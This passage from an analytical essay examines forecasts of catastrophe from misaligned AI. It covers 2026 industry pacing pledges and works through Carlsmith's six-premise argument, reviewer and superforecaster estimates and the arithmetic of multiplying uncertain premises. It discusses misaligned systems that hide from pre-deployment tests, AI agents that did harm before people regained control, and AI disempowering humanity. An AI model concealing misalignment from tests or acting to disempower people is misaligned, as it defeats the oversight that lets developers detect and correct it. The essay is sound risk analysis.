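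Investors didn't seem alarmed. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of the article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. The announcement may not explain the whole rise, because a stockbroker also began recommending the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index. UA.News also cites a Semafor editor's argument that a slowdown could benefit AI companies financially, since each new model costs more than the last. However, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the companies' earlier talk of slowing down had worried some of their customers.

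Anthropic removed much of the detail from the published findings of METR's investigation, including what was driving the faster progress. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check and that the details were also commercially sensitive. Secrecy may therefore slow a race while making it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone is cutting corners, a problem that resembles the race model's result on information.

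### Promises that cost little

On 12 September, Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Altman also said that safety should determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Elon Musk also supported the call. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train AI models, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to UA.News.

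A company can agree that everyone should slow down without committing to go first. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman made clear that pacing did not mean stopping. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. These statements would deserve more weight if a company had turned down something valuable because of them.

Competing companies that agree to pause or slow down together could break the laws against cartels. Siddiqui reports that Altman had discussed a coordinated pause at a staff meeting before Amodei published his essay. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

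On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Signing it required very little of the companies, so it provides almost no evidence about k. It would provide more if an auditor objected to a profitable release and the company held it back.

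In his November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models, Lotz reports. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit. The wait restricts one kind of internal deployment, and a model deployed internally could do harm before its public release. But two weeks is a short time to find a well-hidden fault. Amodei also asks Congress to require independent testing and to let a regulator block dangerous models, because he thinks only a law can ensure that everyone complies. These legal requirements would be close to the minimum standard in the modified race model.

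Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded the same day with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods improved. A company would have to demonstrate strong enough protections before moving to the next level of capability. According to UA.News, they didn't specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this differently. Until they agree on a method, a company could exceed the limit without its rivals being able to prove it.

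## How much the overall probability of catastrophe depends on this step

A forecaster who now thinks developers are more likely to deploy misaligned systems should also raise her probability of catastrophe. How much she should raise it depends on what she expects to happen before and after deployment. We can estimate the increase using Carlsmith's six premises, although premise 3 (alignment difficulty) only approximates the deployment step, and part of that step falls under premise 4 (high-impact failures).

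### The reviewers' numbers

The table gives the estimates of Carlsmith and the people who reviewed his report in 2021 and 2022. As before, the probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. The last column gives each reviewer's own overall estimate, which may not equal the product of the other columns.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
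|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
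| Soares | 85% | – | 95% (different condition) | – | – | – | Over 77% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |

Soares used the three-premise version of the argument, so his 95% for alignment difficulty doesn't assume strong incentives.

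A reviewer's estimate of premise 3 is a poor predictor of their overall risk estimate. In the six-premise version, the first anonymous reviewer gives premise 3 the highest probability of any reviewer, 80%, but puts the overall risk at 2%. Levinstein gives premise 3 a probability of 65% but puts the overall risk at 12%.

If we replace each reviewer's probability for premise 3 with Carlsmith's 40% and leave their other estimates unchanged, Lifland's overall probability of catastrophe falls from 30% to 16%, and Garfinkel's rises from 0.4% to 1.1%. Thorstad's rises four-hundredfold but reaches only 0.009%, because he also doubts that the incentives will be strong and gives permanent disempowerment a 0.5% chance. For most of the reviewers, disagreement with Carlsmith about premise 3 changes the overall probability by a factor of less than three, whereas Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's overall probabilities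 differ by a factor of about 160.

### Changing one premise at a time

The simplest way to test how much an estimate depends on one premise is to change that premise's probability and hold the others fixed. If we vary premise 3 in Carlsmith's estimate, the other five probabilities multiply to 12.8%, so the total is 12.8% of whatever probability we choose for premise 3.

| Premise 3 | Who gives this figure | Overall, with Carlsmith's other figures |
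|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Thorstad | 0.01% |
| 15% | Garfinkel | 1.9% |
| 40% | Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| 58% | Superforecasters, May 2023 | 7.4% |
| 75% | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 9.6% |
| 100% | Nobody in the table above | 12.8% |

Lowering the probability of premise 3 far enough can remove almost all of the risk, but raising it to 100% only multiplies Carlsmith's total by two and a half. Someone who keeps his other estimates therefore can't reach a total of 20% just by becoming more pessimistic about alignment.

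Premise 5 (disempowerment) affects the total just as much, because Carlsmith gives it 40% too. Premises with higher probabilities have less room to rise. Certainty about premise 4 would raise the total to 7.9%, and certainty about premise 6 would raise it only to 5.4%.

The deployment step spans premises 3 and 4, so we can also change them together. If someone accepted Carlsmith's other estimates but was certain of both premises, she would be sure that, wherever there are strong incentives, developers will deploy misaligned systems that do over $1 trillion of damage. Her total probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 would still be only 19.8%.

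When Carlsmith varies all six premises, his estimate of the probability of catastrophe ranges from about 0.1% to about 40%. No premise needs an extreme probability to produce a range that wide. Six premises with a geometric mean of 32% multiply to 0.1%, and six with a geometric mean of 86% multiply to 40%. Moderately raising all six probabilities therefore increases the overall estimate more than raising a single one to 100%.

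These calculations treat the risk as zero if premise 3 is false. Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, and one commenter on the argument thinks people would try unsafe designs out of curiosity or bad judgement even if alignment were easy. Suppose there is still a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure when premise 3 is false, and premises 5 and 6 keep their usual values. Carlsmith's total becomes 6.3%. Lowering premise 3 from 40% to 15% then reduces the total to 3.6%, a 43% reduction, compared with 62% without the extra route.

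### From better tests to a lower total

The detection rate (d) doesn't appear in Carlsmith's premises, so we need a further assumption to connect it with his total. In the last section's example, where developers deploy 10% of the misaligned systems they catch, raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% lowers the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 14% to 9.5%. If the risk of catastrophe fell in proportion, Carlsmith's estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3.5%. If developers deployed half of the misaligned systems they caught, the same improvement in detection would lower his estimate only to 4.7%.

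The assumption of proportionality may be too generous, because those chances are for a single system. If ten developers each face an independent 14% chance of deploying a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 78%. At 9.5% each, it is 63%. Cutting each developer's chance by about a third therefore cuts the chance of at least one such deployment by only about a fifth. With a hundred developers, at least one is almost certain at either rate.

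The benefit of better tests depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, better tests achieve little until they are nearly perfect. If many have to fail before the damage becomes unrecoverable, catching a third more of them could help a great deal. Carlsmith's premise 4 allows for this second case because it counts the systems' combined damage.

### The superforecasters

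Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 of them to review Carlsmith's report, with funding from Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time. Ten were AI experts. The reviewers first worked alone, in September 2022, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. They made their last updates in May 2023.

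The table compares their final medians with Carlsmith's original numbers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
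| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, and the product of their probabilities for those premises is twice his. After premise 4 the products are fairly close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Most of the gap between their overall estimates comes from premise 5, that misaligned systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith gives this a 40% probability, and the superforecasters give it 5%.

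If the superforecasters had kept their first four numbers and used Carlsmith's last two, their product would be 4%, not far below his. Changing premise 3 would affect their product much less. Their other five medians multiply to 0.36%, so even raising premise 3 from 0% to 100% would add only 0.36 percentage points.

The same pattern is starker in individual forecasts. Two superforecasters, one of them an AI expert, both gave premise 3 a probability of 100%. The AI expert gave premise 4 a probability of 0.001% and put the overall risk at 0.000002%, while the other forecaster gave premise 4 a probability of 100% and put the overall risk at 12%.

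When the superforecasters estimated the overall risk directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Such a gap can arise without anyone making a mistake, because the median for each premise can come from a different person, and the product of those medians need not equal the median overall estimate. In September, the product was higher than the direct estimate, with the medians multiplying to 0.9% and a median overall estimate of 0.3%.

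The wording of the question also made a large difference. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would lead to extinction or a drastically curtailed future by 2200. Together those figures imply a risk of 2.4%, more than twice their answer to Carlsmith's question. Some of the difference must come from the later deadline. AGI also differs from an APS system, which they thought 80% likely by 2070.

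Carlsmith moved his own estimate only somewhat towards these numbers. The superforecasters' written arguments didn't persuade him much, and he is unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also points out that premise 6 is largely a question of ethics, which forecasting skill doesn't settle. These are good reasons for caution about the 1%, but the comparison between premises still shows that people can be quite pessimistic about alignment and yet think catastrophe unlikely.

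### Bates's simulation

Bates, a health economist who writes as Froolow, argued in 2022 that forecasters of AI risk pay too little attention to how uncertain each step is. He surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that he dropped the 2070 deadline, took the invention of AGI as given, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that somebody deliberately instructs an AI to cause.

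Multiplying the respondents' average answers to each question gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. Bates also ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the answers together. A single run might therefore combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of all the runs was 1.6%.

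A low estimate for any one step keeps the overall probability low, because multiplying by the later steps cannot raise it. Four steps at 60% multiply to 13%. If the fifth step is 10%, the product falls to 1.3%, and it stays there even if the sixth step is 100%.

However, the 1.6% is a poor guide to betting. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds from each run, which gives very small values a lot of influence. One of his readers explained the problem with a game in which you win only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. If you played many times with a randomly chosen second coin, you would win a quarter of the games, the arithmetic mean of the two chances. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20,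 you should expect to gain $5 a game, but someone who used the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 and refuse to play.

The arithmetic mean of Bates's runs was about 9.6%. Bates replied that he had only a weak preference between the averages, and that his main point was about the spread. A funder might want one plan for a world where the risk is very low and another for a world where it is very high, and a single average doesn't help choose between them. That seems right, but it doesn't justify his calling 1.6% the community's best estimate of the risk.

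Even 9.6% is probably too low as a summary of the survey. People who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about others, but the simulation removes this correlation by mixing different people's answers. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.6%. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% he had started with, though gaps in the survey data may account for some of the increase.

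The low headline figure also depends on a minority of the answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as another reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

To see which step matters most, Bates compared the "safe" runs, with a risk below 3%, with the "dangerous" ones, with a risk above 35%. Excluding the step about deliberate misuse, the answer about disempowerment best separated the two groups. Alignment difficulty was informative too, since hardly any dangerous runs put it at 20% or less. The self-described experts also differed from everyone else mainly on disempowerment. They put the chance that people would fail to stop a misbehaving AI at about 75%, while the others put it at roughly 50%.

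This shows where the respondents disagree, not where action would help. If they had all assigned alignment difficulty a probability of exactly 50%, it would have explained none of the variation in the simulation, but solving alignment would still have removed most of the risk.

### Uncertainty about the premises

The MTAIR project built its version of Carlsmith's argument in the modelling software Analytica. Users can enter their own probability for each premise or choose a reviewer's. They can also replace each probability with a spread of values based on how widely the reviewers disagreed.

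Multiplying the reviewers' median answers to each premise gives a 9.15% risk of catastrophe. Once the model includes the spread of their answers, about one expert in ten would be expected to put the risk above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%. The median of the reviewers' own overall estimates is only about 3%, so here too the product of the medians is a poor substitute for the median forecast.

The model is most instructive when it takes Carlsmith's own figures and gradually widens the spread around each one. The median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, much as in Bates's simulation, while the mean drops only slightly. The mean drops because the model holds each premise's median fixed as the spread widens. The builders report that it wouldn't drop at all if the model held each premise's mean fixed instead.

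Suppose an argument has two premises, each with a 50% chance of being true. The product is 25%. Now suppose instead that each premise's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other's. The four equally likely products are then 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median falls to 9%, but the mean is still 25%, because the one high value offsets the three low ones.

For any two uncertain quantities x and y, the rule is

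mean of (x × y) = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much the two quantities tend to be high or low together. If the premises are independent, it is zero, and uncertainty about them has no effect on the mean of their product. If the two premises in the example should either both be assigned 10% or both be assigned 90%, the product is either 1% or 81%, and its mean rises to 41%.

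A forecaster therefore doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe by being less certain of her estimates. The illusion also reverses if she instead lists six problems that people must solve to avoid catastrophe. Adding uncertainty about the chance of solving each one then lowers the median chance of survival, which makes the world seem more dangerous.

Bates took his method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. The fall in the median is a real effect there, because they were estimating the probability that the number of other civilisations in our galaxy is below one, which depends on the low end of the distribution. The probability of catastrophe depends instead on the mean.

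### Premises that move together

Whatever changes premise 3 will probably change the other premises as well, so holding them fixed is a convenient simplification. For example, a method that exposes misalignment before deployment may also work afterwards, letting people catch failures before they cost $1 trillion and shut systems down before they gain much power.

Suppose better detection cuts premise 3 from 40% to 20%. If nothing else changes, Carlsmith's total halves to 2.6%. If better detection also cuts premise 4 from 65% to 45% and premise 5 from 40% to 30%, the total falls to 1.3%. Changing premise 3 alone would then leave out about a third of the reduction.

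Better tests could also leave misaligned systems that are harder to stop. If the tests mostly catch clumsy systems, the misaligned ones that remain attractive to deploy will be those that hide best, and they may be harder to stop once deployed. With premise 3 at 20% and premise 5 raised from 40% to 60%, the overall probability is 3.9%. Better testing then lowers the probability by about half as much as the simple calculation suggests.

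Competition connects the premises too. A race that pushes developers to deploy misaligned systems may also discourage them from withdrawing those systems after the first failures, which would raise the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 together. Carlsmith's report makes a similar point about alignment methods that make a system more expensive or less capable. Cautious developers who use them are at a disadvantage both before deployment and afterwards, when they try to use aligned systems to contain other people's misaligned ones.

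The order of events can also matter. In a later model, Bates considered whether a misaligned AI would disempower humanity before researchers found a complete solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster struck. Allowing for this lowered his estimate of the risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. Carlsmith's chain of premises doesn't include timing, so it can't represent a delay that gives researchers time to solve alignment. A pause of the kind that AI companies discussed in 2026 might reduce the risk mainly by giving them that time. However, Bates assumed that alignment would be solved in one step and permanently, which probably overstates the value of extra time.

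### The dispute over multiplying many stages

Soares and Kokotajlo both worried that an argument with many stages leads people to underestimate the overall probability. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer if each one is right, but it is difficult to get them right.

A common mistake is to multiply the premises' probabilities without conditioning each one on the earlier premises being true. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a hard world, where premises 3, 4 and 5 are each independently 80% likely, or an easy world, where each is 20% likely. Each premise then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if premise 3 is true, we are probably in the hard world, so the probability of premise 4 rises to 68%. If premise 4 is also true, the probability of premise 5 rises to 76%. The correct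 product is 26%, more than twice the first result.

Another mistake is to avoid extreme probabilities because they feel overconfident. If the right probability for each of six premises is 95%, the product is 74%. Someone who cautiously gives each premise 80% ends up with 26%.

Some forecasters gave overall estimates well above the product of their probabilities for the individual premises. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. One superforecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.4%, with an overall estimate of 15%, and another's multiply to 0.007%, with an overall estimate of 5%. These last two gaps are so large that the superforecasters may have been answering a broader question when they gave their overall estimates. Most of the reviewers' overall estimates closely match their products, either because they conditioned carefully or because they simply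 multiplied.

Good Judgment anticipated the problem and asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimate would differ from the product of their estimates for each stage, and in which direction. Carlsmith checked his own estimate with a version that had only three premises, which also gave about 5%. This is some evidence that his total doesn't depend on the number of stages, though someone who has already settled on 5% may choose numbers that produce it.

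Using fewer stages can have drawbacks. A forecaster who estimates the total probability directly still has to think about testing, deployment and containment, but may do so less carefully. Separate stages also show where forecasters disagree. Without those stages, we wouldn't know that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about alignment.

### Whether survival or catastrophe needs more to go right

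Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring six things to all go wrong. Soares thinks this is backwards and that survival is what requires many things to go right, because many developers will be able to build dangerous systems and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. In his view, people would have to build an aligned system and then use it quickly enough to stop anyone else from deploying a misaligned one.

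A forecaster who assigns correct probabilities will get consistent answers whether she estimates the chance of catastrophe or the chance of survival, since the two add up to one. But the choice affects which possibilities she thinks about, and it greatly affects how much the deployment step seems to matter.

If catastrophe requires six steps that each have an 80% chance of happening, the risk is 26%, and ensuring that nobody deploys a misaligned system eliminates it. If survival instead requires six steps that each have an 80% chance of going right, the risk is 74%. Ensuring that the deployment step goes right then lowers the risk only to 67%, because any of the other five can still fail, while a failure at deployment makes catastrophe certain.

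The better structure depends on whether later safeguards can make up for a bad deployment. The incidents of 2026 fit Carlsmith's structure because OpenAI's agents did harm but people regained control. Soares could answer that those agents were too weak to test his claim, which is about systems that nobody could stop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that humanity could avoid catastrophe without meeting any fixed list of conditions. Estimates that require a list of things to all go right tend to leave out this possibility.

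The Analytica model's builders think forecasters should be uncertain about how to structure the model, and they would like to compare Carlsmith's model with one in which survival requires several things to go right. Participants in the MTAIR workshop thought Carlsmith's version leaned towards optimism, but they didn't want to replace it with a version that leaned towards pessimism.

They also suggested giving broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have come true, as much weight as the detailed argument. Premise 3 would then matter less. Raising its probability from 40% to 58% adds 2.3 percentage points to Carlsmith's total, but would add about 1.2 to a final estimate that gives his argument half the weight.

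### Forecasts since 2023

No forecast published in 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate premise 3, the detection rate, the chance of deployment after a warning, or the risk of catastrophe given that developers have deployed a misaligned system. Carlsmith's "double-digit" figure from November 2025 has no breakdown. Every number in the tables above therefore predates the audits of models with planted faults and the break-in at Hugging Face.

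Anyone using the old numbers has to update them by hand, and premise 3 matters more as the earlier premises become more certain. If a forecaster now considers the first two premises certain and keeps Carlsmith's other 2021 figures, the total is 9.9%. Each ten percentage points on premise 3 then adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk instead of 1.3. Replacing Carlsmith's estimate for premise 3 with Garfinkel's 15% would give a total of 3.7%, the superforecasters' 58% would give 14.3%, and 100% would give 24.7%.
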